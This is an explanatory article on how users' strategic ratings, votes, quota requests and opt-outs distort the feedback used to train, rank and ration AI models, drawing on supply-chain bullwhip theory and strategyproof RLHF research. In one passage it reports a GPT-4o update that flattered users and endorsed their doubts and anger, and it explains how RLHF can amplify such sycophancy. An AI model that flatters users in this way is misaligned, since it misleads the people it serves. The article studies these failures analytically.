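# How strategic behaviour by users distorts the feedback signals used to train and steer AI

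## The signals AI developers collect and how users can bend them

Users of AI services such as ChatGPT and Claude rate answers, vote for one model over another, ask for higher limits, complain and cancel subscriptions. The companies that run these services use records of these actions to train new models and manage existing ones. Each such record is a *feedback signal*. A *feedback pipeline* is the process in which somebody collects these signals, adds them up, and changes a model, a price or a limit that users then experience.

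A user who knows or guesses that her behaviour today affects the service she gets next month may act differently to get better service. The record of her behaviour then no longer shows what she needs or likes. Supply chain researchers have known a version of this problem for decades, in which shops that fear a shortage order more goods than they can sell. AI researchers began studying it much more recently.

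### What developers record, and what they do with it

| Signal | What the developer sees | Decisions it feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Paired comparison | Which of two answers a person prefers | Training; choice between candidate models |
| Thumbs up or down | Approval or disapproval of one answer | Training; whether to launch an update |
| Public vote | Preference between two anonymous models | Leaderboard rank; which version a lab releases |
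| Token count | How much text a user has the model read and write | Capacity, prices, usage limits |
| Quota request | The ceiling a customer asks for | That customer's limit; capacity |
| Complaint | What a user objects to | Repair or withdrawal of an update |
| Cancellation | Who leaves, and when | Prices, features, which models to keep |
| Rate of flagged conversations | How often software marks a chat as breaking the rules | Enforcement; looser or tighter safeguards |

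On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the change partly to a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Before the launch, the company had also tested the model on a small group of users, looking at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. The results were good, and OpenAI gave them more weight than the unease of some expert testers. After two days of monitoring, which included user feedback, it began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI had used thumbs ratings both to train the model and to decide whether to launch it, and a test that relies on the same signal as the training is poorly suited to catching errors in that signal.

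Public votes come mostly from Arena, a website that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports more than 10 million such evaluations, and annualised revenue of $100 million from selling analyses of them to labs and other firms. The site, then called LMArena, told voters that their preferences had already changed how labs train models, which ones they release and what they improve next. It had a commercial interest in saying so, but it also tests unreleased models under codenames and gives some of the data to their developers, so votes can affect products.

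Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes and a provider bills for. When a provider is short of computing power, token counts and quota requests are obvious guides for dividing it among users, because they reflect past use and stated need. But some employers have encouraged heavy token use for its own sake, which makes the counts less reliable. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven.

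### From a click to a changed model

The best-known route from human judgement to a model's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out three steps:

1. Developers train a language model to answer questions instead of merely continuing a text.
2. People compare answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a single number for how much people would like it.
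3. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In step 2, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model. If answer A scores *d* points more than answer B, the probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), so a lead of one point means that about 73% of judgements should favour A. The formula allows for people who sometimes choose the worse answer, but it has no term for people who do so on purpose. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that RLHF methods assume a true reward function that human judgements reflect, up to noise. Deliberately false comparisons shift the scores, and the reward model then carries that shift over to answers that no person has judged.

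RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on a large amount of text. Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and use AI systems to supply some of the judgements. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models. Depending on the product, feedback from its own users may help train the next version or only help the company compare candidate models. A click that is never used in training may therefore still influence which model the company releases.

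### What counts as strategic

*Strategic behaviour* means acting differently from how one otherwise would in order to change what the system does later. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) defines this formally for services that recommend songs or videos. A naive user responds to each item in whatever way gives her the highest immediate payoff. A strategic user responds so as to maximise her expected total payoff over *T* rounds, given her belief about how the algorithm turns today's response into tomorrow's recommendation. If *T* is 1, the two behave identically because there are no later recommendations to influence. A strategic user distorts the feedback even if her belief about the algorithm is wrong.

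This definition leaves out most of the problems with human feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists inattention, strategy, ideology and how platforms recruit labellers as influences on what labellers report, and a real dataset presumably reflects a mixture of these.

Random error is the mildest of these problems. Tired labellers sometimes click the wrong button, but their mistakes go in different directions and largely cancel with enough data. Strategic errors have a common cause, so they may all bias the result in the same direction. If they do, a larger sample makes the wrong answer look more certain.

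People can also hold inconsistent preferences, such as wanting junk videos in the evening and regretting them in the morning. Cen and colleagues distinguish this from strategic behaviour because the conflict is within the user and would exist even without an algorithm to influence. A labeller's taste can also drift over a long series of comparisons.

Honest bias can also distort feedback, because many people sincerely like answers that agree with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how training can amplify this bias, even if no user lies. To a first approximation, if the learned reward is higher on average for answers that endorse the user's belief than for answers that do not, optimisation pushes the model towards endorsement. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o episode, that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, fits this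 account far better than it fits deliberate manipulation by users.

Finally, a saboteur wants to damage the service or plant something in it, whereas a strategic user wants to be better served. The two can overlap, since someone who votes for her favourite model from twenty accounts is both a user and an attacker. Voting theorists call a rule *false-name-proof* if nobody can gain by taking part several times. Developers can distort a signal too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Arena's policy at the time let a few favoured companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the score of the version they finally chose. In simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, even though every voter was sincere.

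### Misreporting, hoarding and withholding

*Misreporting* is sending a signal that does not match one's real need or preference. For example, a user who gets a good answer that is longer than she likes might click thumbs down in the hope that future versions will write less, and the developer then records the answer as bad.

*Hoarding* means actually taking more of something, or taking it earlier, because one expects a shortage. For example, a programmer who hears that an AI coding service will soon tighten its limits might start a month's worth of jobs this week. The provider counts his token use accurately, but that count is a poor guide to what he will need next month.

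*Withholding* means giving less signal, or none, by not rating, opting out or leaving. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that ChatGPT's Temporary Chats neither create memories nor train models. A parent might use one for a child's homework so that ChatGPT does not later treat the parent as a ten-year-old. Others use the mode only for privacy, but the gap in the data looks the same. Privacy concerns can also suppress ratings, because OpenAI may use a whole conversation once a user rates an answer in it, even if that user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar arrangement for business customers, whose rated conversations are stored for up to five years. Cautious users therefore have good reason not to rate answers, which skews the ratings towards less cautious users.

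These behaviours usually start with an expectation. If people expect scarcity, the natural response is to get in early, which is hoarding. If they expect rationing, they think the supplier will cut their requests according to an *allocation rule*, the rule it uses to divide scarce supply. A firm that needs 100 units of capacity and expects to receive half of whatever it requests has a reason to request 200. Such *order inflation* is a form of misreporting, and *ration gaming* covers both inflated requests and hoarding in response to rationing.

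An expected policy change can distort signals even when nothing is scarce. In 2025 Anthropic gave users of its consumer plans until 28 September to decide whether their conversations could train its models. According to the news article *Anthropic privacy update*, if users agreed, the company would store their conversations for up to five years. Users who disliked the new terms could keep conversations out of future training by opting out or deleting old chats. Users can also inflate a signal if they suspect that a company will retire a model once its traffic falls, because they may keep sending it requests they do not need answered.

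### The bullwhip effect

In the 1990s managers at Procter & Gamble looked into the orders for Pampers, its brand of nappies. Babies use nappies at a steady rate, and sales in shops fluctuated only moderately. Distributors' orders to the company fluctuated more, and the company's own orders to its suppliers more still. This is the *bullwhip effect*: orders vary more than the final demand behind them, and increasingly so further up the supply chain. In 1997 Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, in *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, traced it to four causes:

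- **Forecast updating.** Each firm treats incoming orders as news about future demand, adds a safety margin, and passes a bigger swing on to its own supplier.
- **Order batching.** Firms save up small needs into large orders, partly because each order costs money to process. The supplier sees a spike and then nothing.
- **Price changes.** Customers stock up during a discount and stop buying when it ends.
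- **Rationing and shortage gaming.** When supply covers only half of all orders and the manufacturer fills half of each, customers who see this coming exaggerate what they need.

Hewlett-Packard could not keep up with demand for its LaserJet III printer, so it rationed the printer among resellers. Orders surged, and managers could not tell real demand from phantom orders placed to secure a better allocation. When the company lifted the restrictions, many resellers cancelled their orders, but the company had already spent millions of dollars on surplus stock and unnecessary capacity.

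An order in that situation closely resembles a feedback signal. The supplier can see only the request, not the need behind it, and the person making the request knows that the supplier's decision will affect them. Companies that want higher usage limits from a provider with limited computing capacity are in nearly the same position as the resellers who wanted printers.

The first three causes, however, require no attempt to influence the supplier. Lee and colleagues argue that even gaming is a sound economic response to the way the supply chain works, so they advise companies to change the chain rather than blame managers. Erratic orders therefore don't prove gaming. Similarly, a jump in token use may reflect a price cut or the start of a new billing month.

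### Where the likeness fails

When resellers order printers from a limited stock, each gains by asking for more, because more printers for one reseller means fewer for another. A rating, by contrast, usually helps to choose one model that many people share, so nobody gets a larger portion of it by exaggerating their rating.

Inflated orders all err upwards, whereas a dishonest rater exaggerates towards whatever result she wants. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of three people who rate an answer from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6. The third thinks it deserves a 3 but reports 0 to offset the other ratings, which lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to her own view. The median stays at 6 either way. Someone who loved the answer could exaggerate upwards, and the two lies would partly cancel, which cannot happen when every order is inflated.

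Users also have a weaker motive to lie than resellers do. A reseller that doubles its order can expect a visibly larger delivery, but one vote among 10 million changes almost nothing, so a selfish user has little reason to lie and perhaps even less to vote. LMArena argues that its votes are high quality because voters are unpaid and act from genuine interest. Not paying voters removes one reason to vote carelessly, but an unpaid voter can still care a great deal which company wins.

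False ratings are also harder to discover afterwards than phantom orders. Hewlett-Packard learned that many of its orders were phantoms when customers cancelled them. A user who gives a thumbs down to influence the AI, rather than to report an honest opinion, has nothing to cancel later, so the developer may never find out.

So the supply-chain evidence should apply best to quota requests and to usage under limits, where AI customers compete for a limited supply. It is a much weaker guide to votes and ratings that shape a shared model. Personalised services fit neither case well, because a user whose clicks mainly determine what she herself sees next doesn't compete with anyone for a share, but has a large influence over the result and a strong incentive to use it.

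## Theory of shortage: why people ask for more than they need

*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) gives a simple mathematical model of each of the four causes of the bullwhip effect. Two of these models, on forecast updating and shortage gaming, show how requests can mislead a supplier about demand. John Sterman had earlier attributed similar swings in orders, in an experiment with human players, to errors of judgement. The customers in Lee and colleagues' models make no errors. They know the probabilities and minimise their costs, but their requests still give the supplier a distorted picture of demand.

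### Forecasts that overshoot

Suppose a shop's weekly sales follow this rule:

D(t) = d + ρD(t−1) + u(t)

D(t) is this week's sales, d is a constant, and u(t) is a random surprise with mean zero and variance σ². ρ measures how strongly one week's sales carry over into the next. If ρ is 0, a good week doesn't help predict the next. If ρ is 0.5, half of any rise above the average lasts into the next week, a quarter into the week after that, and so on.

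Goods arrive ν weeks after the shop orders them, so the shop tries to have enough stock, on its shelves and on the way, to cover expected sales over that time. After a good week, it orders enough to replace what it sold, plus extra because it now expects to sell more. Its best order is last week's sales plus ρ(1−ρ^(ν+1))/(1−ρ) times the latest change in sales.

With ρ = 0.5 and ν = 2, the multiple is 0.875. If sales have been steady at 100 and jump to 120, the shop orders 120 + 0.875 × 20 = 137.5. Without further shocks, sales fall to 110 the next week, and the shop orders only about 101. The supplier therefore sees orders rise and fall more sharply than the shop's sales.

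Over many weeks, the variance of orders exceeds the variance of demand by

2ρ(1−ρ^(ν+1))(1−ρ^(ν+2))σ² / ((1+ρ)(1−ρ)²).

Demand has variance σ²/(1−ρ²), so the ratio of order variance to demand variance is 1 + 2ρ(1−ρ^(ν+1))(1−ρ^(ν+2))/(1−ρ). For ρ = 0.5, the ratio is 1.75 if goods arrive at once (ν = 0) and about 2.64 if they take two weeks. With the two-week delay, orders typically swing about 1.6 times as widely as sales. Longer delays push the ratio towards 3. Delay raises the ratio much more when demand is more persistent. For ρ = 0.8, it is about 3.3 at two weeks and approaches 9 as the delay grows.

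The result holds only if ρ is positive. If ρ were negative, so that good weeks tended to follow bad ones, the same formula would give orders that vary less than sales. Lee and colleagues also assume that the shop can return surplus stock for free, which they admit is unusual. This assumption matters only when sales fall so sharply that the shop would want to place a negative order, which is rare when surprises are small compared with average sales.

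If the supplier then forecasts from the shop's exaggerated orders, her own orders to a factory exaggerate the change in demand further. Something similar could happen with AI quotas. A software company that builds on an AI model sees its user numbers jump, expects further growth, and asks the AI provider for a limit well above its present use, or an even higher one if approval takes weeks. A provider who treats these requests as demand and orders chips to match amplifies the swing again, although nobody has lied. Lee and colleagues studied goods that a shop can store, whereas unused quota does not accumulate, so the direction of the effect is more likely to carry over than a figure such as 2.64.

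### The rationing game

The second model adds the possibility of a shortage. *N* identical retailers order from one manufacturer. Each retailer knows the probability of each level of demand, but she must order before she learns her actual demand or the manufacturer's output. If total orders exceed output, the manufacturer divides the output in proportion to the orders, so a retailer who ordered a tenth of the total receives a tenth of the output. Each missed sale costs a retailer *p*, and each unsold unit costs her *h*.

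If supply were unlimited, the retailer would face the newsvendor problem, named after a seller who must decide in the morning how many papers to buy for the day. The best order covers demand with probability p/(p+h), where p is the cost of a missed sale and h is the cost of a leftover unit. If p is 3 and h is 1, the retailer should order enough to cover demand three times out of four.

Suppose supply may run short, and a retailer orders slightly more than the newsvendor amount. If supply is ample, the extra unit costs her almost nothing, because at that amount the expected gain and loss from one more unit exactly balance. If supply is short, she will get less than she wants, but the larger order gets her a larger share. The other retailers have the same incentive, so in equilibrium, meaning a set of orders that no retailer would want to change on her own, everyone orders at least the newsvendor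 amount. Lee and colleagues prove that everyone orders strictly more than this if the probability distributions of supply and demand have no gaps.

A simplified version with two retailers shows how large the effect can be. Each faces demand that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and the costs are still 3 and 1. With unlimited supply, each orders 75. Now suppose supply is either ample or limited to 100 units in total. If the chance of a shortage is 50%, each orders about 83 in equilibrium. If it is 90%, each orders 225, more than twice the highest possible demand. In a shortage, each still receives 50, because both have exaggerated equally. A retailer who had honestly ordered 75 against a rival's 225 would have received 25.

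A retailer limits these orders only because supply may turn out to be ample, and she would then have to take everything she asked for. If a shortage is certain, that risk disappears. Bakal, Erkip and Güllü (2011), in *Value of supplier's capacity information in a two-echelon supply chain*, cite a proof by Rong and colleagues that the game then has no equilibrium. Bakal and colleagues also find that an equilibrium may not exist in other cases, unless retailers have to pay for their orders well before delivery.

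The bullwhip effect arises because retailers fear shortage only some of the time, so they order roughly what they need in slack periods and far more in busy ones. If they always asked for three times what they needed, the supplier could divide by three. The fear of shortage also compounds the forecasting effect. A retailer whose sales jump expects higher demand, guesses that other retailers have seen the same jump, and orders extra to get stock before they do.

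A company asking an AI provider for a higher usage limit has even less reason to ask only for what it needs. It typically pays for the tokens it uses and not for the unused part of its limit, so its version of *h* is close to zero. If the theory carries over, such companies should inflate their requests more than the printer resellers did. A contract for reserved capacity, which the customer pays for even if it goes unused, is much closer to the situation Lee and colleagues modelled.

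### How the allocation rule changes the incentive

Lee and colleagues assumed that the manufacturer divides scarce goods in proportion to orders. Bakal and colleagues note that this rule is one of the most common in practice because it is simple and looks fair, since whoever asks for more presumably needs more. But unlike other rules, it gives buyers a reason to order more than they need.

Suppose an AI provider has 100 units of computing capacity, and one customer needs 40 while another needs 80. If both ask for what they need, the proportional rule gives them 33.3 and 66.7. The smaller customer can get her full 40 by asking for 53.3, since 53.3 is 40% of the new total of 133.3. That leaves the larger customer with 60, and he now has to ask for 213.3 to get his 80. The smaller customer then asks for 142.2, and the larger for 568.9. Each round multiplies the requests by 2.67, and the requests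 never settle, because no division of 100 units can satisfy both customers.

Under a linear rule, the provider subtracts the same amount from every request until the total fits. If both customers request what they need, they get 30 and 70. The smaller customer can get 40 by asking for 60, the larger can then get back to 80 by asking for 120, and each further round adds 40 to both requests. Requests grow more slowly than under the proportional rule, but they still grow without end.

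*An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity* (Lariviere and Cachon, 1999) shows that both rules can leave the game without an equilibrium. A retailer can then justify any order above her real need. This is worse for the supplier than predictable exaggeration. If the supplier knew that everyone doubled their orders, she could halve them, but without a stable level of inflation she cannot infer need from orders.

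Under the uniform rule, the provider sets one cap for everybody, as high as capacity allows, and each customer gets the smaller of her request and the cap. With honest requests, the smaller customer gets 40 and the larger gets the remaining 60. If the larger customer asks for more, he still gets 60. If the smaller customer asks for more than 40, she may receive up to 50, but she has no use for the extra. Lariviere and Cachon prove that this game always has exactly one equilibrium, in which all customers order what they want.

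A ranked, or *lexicographic*, rule also removes the reward for exaggeration. The provider ranks customers and fills each request as far as possible before moving to the next. Customers near the front get everything they ask for, so exaggerating only brings them more than they want, while those near the back get what is left however much they ask for.

| Rule | Smaller customer gets (asks for 40) | Larger customer gets (asks for 80) | Larger customer gets if he asks for 100 instead |
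|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 33.3 | 66.7 | 71.4 |
| Linear | 30 | 70 | 80 |
| Uniform | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Ranked, smaller first | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Ranked, larger first | 20 | 80 | 100, of which he can use 80 |

Honesty under these rules depends on conditions that an AI provider may not meet. The uniform rule, for example, requires the provider to tell customers apart. If the larger customer splits his request between two accounts that each ask for 40, the provider sees three equal requests and gives each 33.3. The larger customer then gets 66.7 instead of 60, and the smaller one gets 33.3 instead of 40.

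The proof for the uniform rule also assumes that retailers sell in separate markets. Liu (2012), in *Equilibrium Analysis of Capacity Allocation with Demand Competition*, dropped that assumption and let two retailers compete for the same buyers. In one numerical case, with quantities multiplied by 100, the stronger retailer would sell about 37 units and the weaker about 12 if supply were unlimited. A capacity of 52 is enough for both, yet in equilibrium each orders at least 26 and receives 26. The uniform rule entitles the weaker retailer to half the capacity, and claiming that half raises its profit by about 50% because it takes stock away from its rival. Two start-ups that sell competing products built on the same AI model would have the same motive.

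If a ranked rule goes by subscription plan, a customer can move up only by paying for a better plan. If it goes by the order in which requests arrive, customers have a reason to ask early. Bray, Yao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* that a ranked rule does not prevent runs on stock, because a shop that hoards before a shortage really wants what it orders.

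### Limits based on past use

A supplier can also ignore requests and allocate goods according to what customers bought before. Most car makers in the United States did this in the 1990s under a system called *turn-and-earn*, in which a dealer who sold one car in one period earned one car for the next. Lee and colleagues recommended rules of this kind as a remedy for inflated orders, since a dealer cannot raise his past sales by placing a larger order.

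When a supplier allocates scarce stock by past sales, a retailer can get a larger share by selling more beforehand. Cachon and Lariviere (1999), in *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales*, modelled two retailers in separate regions who buy from one supplier with a fixed price and fixed capacity. A slack period comes first, and a busy one may follow. In the second period, the supplier reserves capacity for the retailer who sold more in the first, equal to the difference in their sales, and splits the rest equally. Each extra unit a retailer sells in the slack period therefore brings half a unit more in the busy one.

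Suppose each retailer would earn most by selling 150 units in the slack period and 350 in the busy one, capacity is 500 per period, and everyone knows that the busy period is coming. If the supplier simply split capacity in half, each retailer would sell 150 and then 250. Under turn-and-earn, selling a few units beyond 150 costs almost nothing, because profit barely changes near its peak, while a few more units in the busy period are worth a good deal. Cachon and Lariviere's equilibrium for this situation has each retailer selling

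q = q_low + (φ/4)(2q_high − K)

in the slack period. Here q_low and q_high are the ideal sales in the two periods, K is capacity, and φ is the probability that the second period is busy. With these numbers q is 200. Both retailers sell 50 units too many, neither gets ahead of the other, and each still receives 250 in the busy period. They have given up 11% of their slack-period profit merely to avoid falling behind. The supplier sells 400 units in the slack period instead of 300.

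At a given price and capacity, the supplier never loses from turn-and-earn and the retailers never gain. The results are more mixed if the supplier can choose price and capacity in advance. In 19 of the 36 numerical scenarios that Cachon and Lariviere calculated, she used the rule to raise her profit, by more than half in four cases. The retailers did better in four scenarios, because she built more capacity or charged less, and in three the supply chain as a whole earned less. The rule is most wasteful when capacity is very tight. The supplier then sells everything in both periods anyway, so the rule only makes retailers sell goods early that they should have stored for the busy period.

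Cachon and Lariviere suspect that such a rule can also keep the leading dealers ahead, because a dealer with few cars cannot sell enough to earn a larger allocation. One dealer in Kellogg, Idaho, a town of 3,000 people, sold 4,000 Dodge trucks a year by pricing aggressively and drawing customers from far away. A Dodge dealer in Boise, the state capital, received about 720 vehicles.

This does not contradict Lee and colleagues, who were concerned that inflated orders hide information from the supplier. In Cachon and Lariviere's model, everyone knows the state of demand from the start. Allocation by past sales may well stop customers from inflating their orders but still lead them to inflate their sales.

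An AI provider who set next month's limit according to this month's token use would create the same incentive. A team would have a reason to run low-value jobs in a quiet month to keep its limit for a busy one. This would be hoarding rather than misreporting, because the team really uses the tokens. If the team pays by the token, it bears the cost itself and the provider earns money from chips that might otherwise be idle, much as in the model. If the team pays a flat monthly fee, the extra use costs it nothing, so the incentive is stronger and the provider pays for the waste.

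### What honest requests cost

Suppliers use rules that don't reward honesty, even when rules that do are available, partly because honest requests don't guarantee a good division.

Suppose again that two customers need 40 and 80 units, and that each missing unit reduces profit by more than the one before, so that a customer who falls short by *x* units loses *x*² in profit. Under the uniform rule, the smaller customer loses nothing and the larger falls short by 20, for a total loss of 400. A provider who knew both needs would spread the shortfall evenly, giving 30 and 70, for a total loss of 200. The linear rule produces this same allocation when requests are honest. But it gives both customers a reason to exaggerate, and once they do, the provider no longer knows whose need is greater.

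*Capacity Choice and Allocation* (Cachon and Lariviere, 1999) proves that no rule that induces retailers to order truthfully also maximises their total profit. To maximise the total, a supplier has to give more to retailers with greater needs. If she learns about those needs only from orders, retailers can get more by exaggerating. An AI provider faces an equivalent choice between an equal cap, which encourages honest requests but restricts the heaviest users most, and a rule that responds to stated need, which invites exaggeration.

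*Capacity Choice and Allocation* also shows that a supplier may build more capacity under an allocation rule that retailers can manipulate than under one that makes them truthful. Her capacity will still look far too small next to the orders, because retailers inflate them. Switching to a truthful rule can reduce the supplier's profit, the supply chain's total profit and even the retailers' profits, so Cachon and Lariviere conclude that truth-telling is "not a universally desirable goal".

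This conclusion is a fair warning against treating honesty as an end in itself, but it concerns profits from dividing up goods. An AI provider may also use this year's requests to forecast next year's demand. Inflated requests make that forecast less accurate, a harm that comparing profits in a single round of orders would miss.

### Duplicate orders

Customers can also order the amount they need from several suppliers at once. *The Impact of Duplicate Orders on Demand Estimation and Capacity Investment* (Armony and Plambeck, 2005) models a manufacturer that sells through two distributors. A customer who finds one distributor out of stock sometimes tries the other. If that one is out of stock too, she orders from both and cancels the second order when the first delivery arrives. A customer who has waited too long cancels all her orders.

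Armony and Plambeck prove that a manufacturer who does not know about the duplicates will overestimate both the rate of demand and the rate of cancellation. Suppose 100 customers each want one unit, 40 of them order from both distributors, and all 100 are willing to wait for delivery. The manufacturer sees 140 orders and 40 cancellations. She concludes that demand is 40% higher than it is and that more than a quarter of her customers lost patience.

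Overestimating demand gives her a reason to build more capacity, but overestimating customers' impatience can give her a reason to build less, because she expects the backlog to shrink soon without it. This may explain the paper's most surprising result, that a manufacturer who overlooks duplicate orders can invest too little in the short term. In the long run, if demand is stable, she invests too much.

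The model was a response to events at the networking equipment maker Cisco, which wrote off $2.2 billion of inventory in 2001. In MHL News' *invisible duplicate orders impact sales forecasts*, Plambeck argues that Cisco failed to allow for duplicates in its backlog and so kept expecting high demand after the technology economy had begun to slow. Armony and Plambeck's results suggest that estimation errors, not just the downturn, caused the write-off. In other cases the causes are harder to separate. Goncalves (2002), in *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate to Great Bubbles?*, recounts that Intel planned a new plant when it was short of Pentium III processors in November 1999, and later warned that its revenue would fall short. Intel blamed both cancellations by large customers and the slowing economy.

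Duplicate requests should be at least as common for AI capacity, since applying to a second provider takes little effort. A company that cannot get a high enough limit from one AI provider may request the same capacity from another, or from a cloud company that resells the same model. Each supplier then counts the full amount as demand for its own capacity. Once one supplier approves the request, the company can leave its other requests open and any spare limits unused, so a provider that plans from approved limits may keep counting demand that has gone elsewhere.

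## Theory of feedback: why raters misreport to a system that learns from them

People who rate a shared model are more like voters in an election than like resellers competing for scarce printers. The uniform cap that led resellers to order truthfully has no obvious counterpart here. The risk of unsold stock, which limited their orders, has none either, because a false click carries no greater penalty than an honest one.

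### Models that change their own data

Machine-learning researchers first studied how people game models that judge them. In 2016 Hardt and colleagues called this problem *strategic classification*. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a credit score of at least 60. Applicants can add up to ten points by opening accounts they don't need, which doesn't make them more likely to repay. Everyone with a true score of 50 or more can then get a loan. If the bank foresees this, it can require a score of 70 and lend only to people with true scores of 60 or more, as it originally intended. But those with true scores below 70 now have to open useless accounts to qualify.

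In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues introduced the broader idea of *performative prediction*, in which a model, once in use, changes the data its developer collects next. According to *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026), they showed that strategic classification is a special case and found conditions under which repeated retraining can overcome the feedback.

In a toy example, the average outcome is always 10 plus half of the latest prediction. A prediction of 10 leads to an outcome of 15. The developer retrains the model to predict 15, and the outcome becomes 17.5. With repeated retraining, predictions and outcomes both settle at 20, but the model is accurate only about behaviour that it helped to cause. If outcomes moved by more than predictions did, retraining would never settle.

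### A user who hides what she likes

Loan applicants react to a rule that a bank has already chosen, but users of a service that keeps learning can also influence what it learns about them. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models this as a repeated game between one user and one platform.

The platform first commits to an algorithm and a set of user types it can tell apart. The user, who knows both, then decides how she will respond to recommendations. In each round the platform recommends something, she clicks or ignores it, and the platform updates its estimate of her type by Bayes' rule. A naive user clicks on whatever she likes, while a strategic user works out which type the platform will eventually take her for and chooses the behaviour that gets her the best long-run recommendations, allowing for the effort of acting against her inclinations.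 Since she cares only about the long run, the platform can't discourage her from doing this by waiting before it uses new data.

Cen and colleagues illustrate the game with horror films and comedies. To put numbers on it, suppose the platform has ten of each, and a user likes eight of the horror films and two of the comedies. The platform sorts users into horror fans, comedy fans and people who click on anything. If she clicks on even one comedy, the platform classes her as someone who clicks on anything and shows her equal numbers of both, so she likes five in every ten films she is shown. If she ignores the two comedies she likes, she gets almost nothing but horror and likes about eight in ten. The platform earns money from clicks, so it gains from her deception too. More generally, if the user and the platform have exactly the same goal, a strategic user never leaves the platform worse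 off than a naive one, as long as the algorithm stays the same.

Her clicks can mislead the platform when it wants to change the algorithm. Suppose it considers a filter that would almost stop it recommending "toxic" films. The filter would catch nine of the horror films, including all eight that she likes, and the eight comedies that she dislikes. Because she has never clicked on a comedy in the platform's records, it predicts that the filter will reduce clicks. In fact she would start clicking only on comedies, the platform would take her for a comedy fan, and nearly every film it showed her would be one she likes. The platform may therefore reject a change that would have helped them both. Its existing forecasts would not reveal the mistake, because they correctly predict her behaviour under the old algorithm.

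Cen and colleagues prove a stronger version of this. Even if the platform can represent almost any pattern of behaviour, its forecast for some user can be wrong by almost the largest possible amount under a new algorithm nearly identical to the old one. This is an existence proof, so it doesn't establish how often forecasts fail this badly. They also show that a platform can lose money by adding a more accurate user type. If the new type fits the user's altered clicks better but brings her worse recommendations, she has to change her behaviour again, perhaps in a way that is less profitable for the platform.

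AI developers often reuse data this way. Suppose a user enjoys a chatbot's jokes but rates them poorly to keep them out of her work emails. Her ratings may give her a better assistant today. But if the developer later builds separate modes for work and leisure and trains both on the old ratings, the leisure mode will also lack the jokes she enjoys.

### Can the developer correct for exaggeration?

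A developer who expects users to exaggerate could try to discount their reports. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) studies how much information the reports still convey when users and developer each anticipate the other's strategy. In its model, users face no direct penalty for what they report, and the developer cannot verify it.

Suppose answer length runs from 0 to 1, and the length the developer considers right for a user is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale. Each user wants answers longer than that by an amount *b*. If the developer took exact requests at face value, everyone would add *b*. If it subtracted *b* to compensate, everyone would add 2*b*, and so on. Exact requests therefore carry no reliable information, but a cruder choice between "short" and "long" still can. With *b* = 0.1, users whose right length is below 0.3 ask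 for short answers and get 0.15, while the rest ask for long ones and get 0.65. A user at 0.3 wants 0.4, halfway between the two, so she has no reason to switch.

The dividing line is at 1/2 − 2*b*. When *b* reaches 1/4, the line falls to zero, everyone asks for long answers, and the developer learns nothing. Aryal and colleagues prove that some information can get through, however large the conflict, if users differ in several respects and the uncertainty is symmetric in all directions. For example, a conflict over length need not stop users from reporting honestly which tone they prefer. This isn't guaranteed, because an equilibrium in which reports are uninformative also always exists.

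### One false labeller among many

Developers who use RLHF must combine the judgements of many people. A method of combining them is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask whether existing methods are strategyproof. In their model, *k* labellers each judge a fixed set of comparisons. Each labeller values an answer by a weighted sum of its features, such as brevity or accuracy, using her own weights. She cares about how the finished model behaves, and she can misreport by choosing as if she had different weights. The developer wants to maximise the labellers' average satisfaction.

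Pessimistic Social Welfare and MaxMin-RLHF are both designed for labellers who disagree, but neither is strategyproof, meaning that a labeller can gain by misreporting. Pessimistic Social Welfare is designed to maximise total satisfaction. Suppose Ann values only brevity and Ben values only references. Answer style A scores 1/2 on both features, while style B scores 3/4 on brevity and has no references. If both labellers are honest, A wins with a total of 1 against 3/4. But suppose Ann pretends to dislike references as strongly as she likes brevity. The method then counts her satisfaction as 0 for A and 3/4 for B, so B wins by 3/4 to 1/2. Ann's real satisfaction rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and Ben's falls from 1/2 to 0. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to maximise the satisfaction of the least satisfied labeller.

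The damage can be far worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic labeller can make the model that Pessimistic Social Welfare produces almost arbitrarily bad. To illustrate their construction with numbers, suppose a hundred labellers care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 0.01, and one more cares only about wit. Style A scores 0.990 on accuracy and nothing else. Style B scores 0.1 on wit, 0.995 on length, which nobody cares about, and nothing on accuracy. If everyone is honest, A wins easily. If the last labeller instead claims to care only about length, with a weight of 1, B wins by 0.995 to 0.990. The group's true satisfaction then falls from 0.99 to 0.1, and it would fall further if B were less witty.

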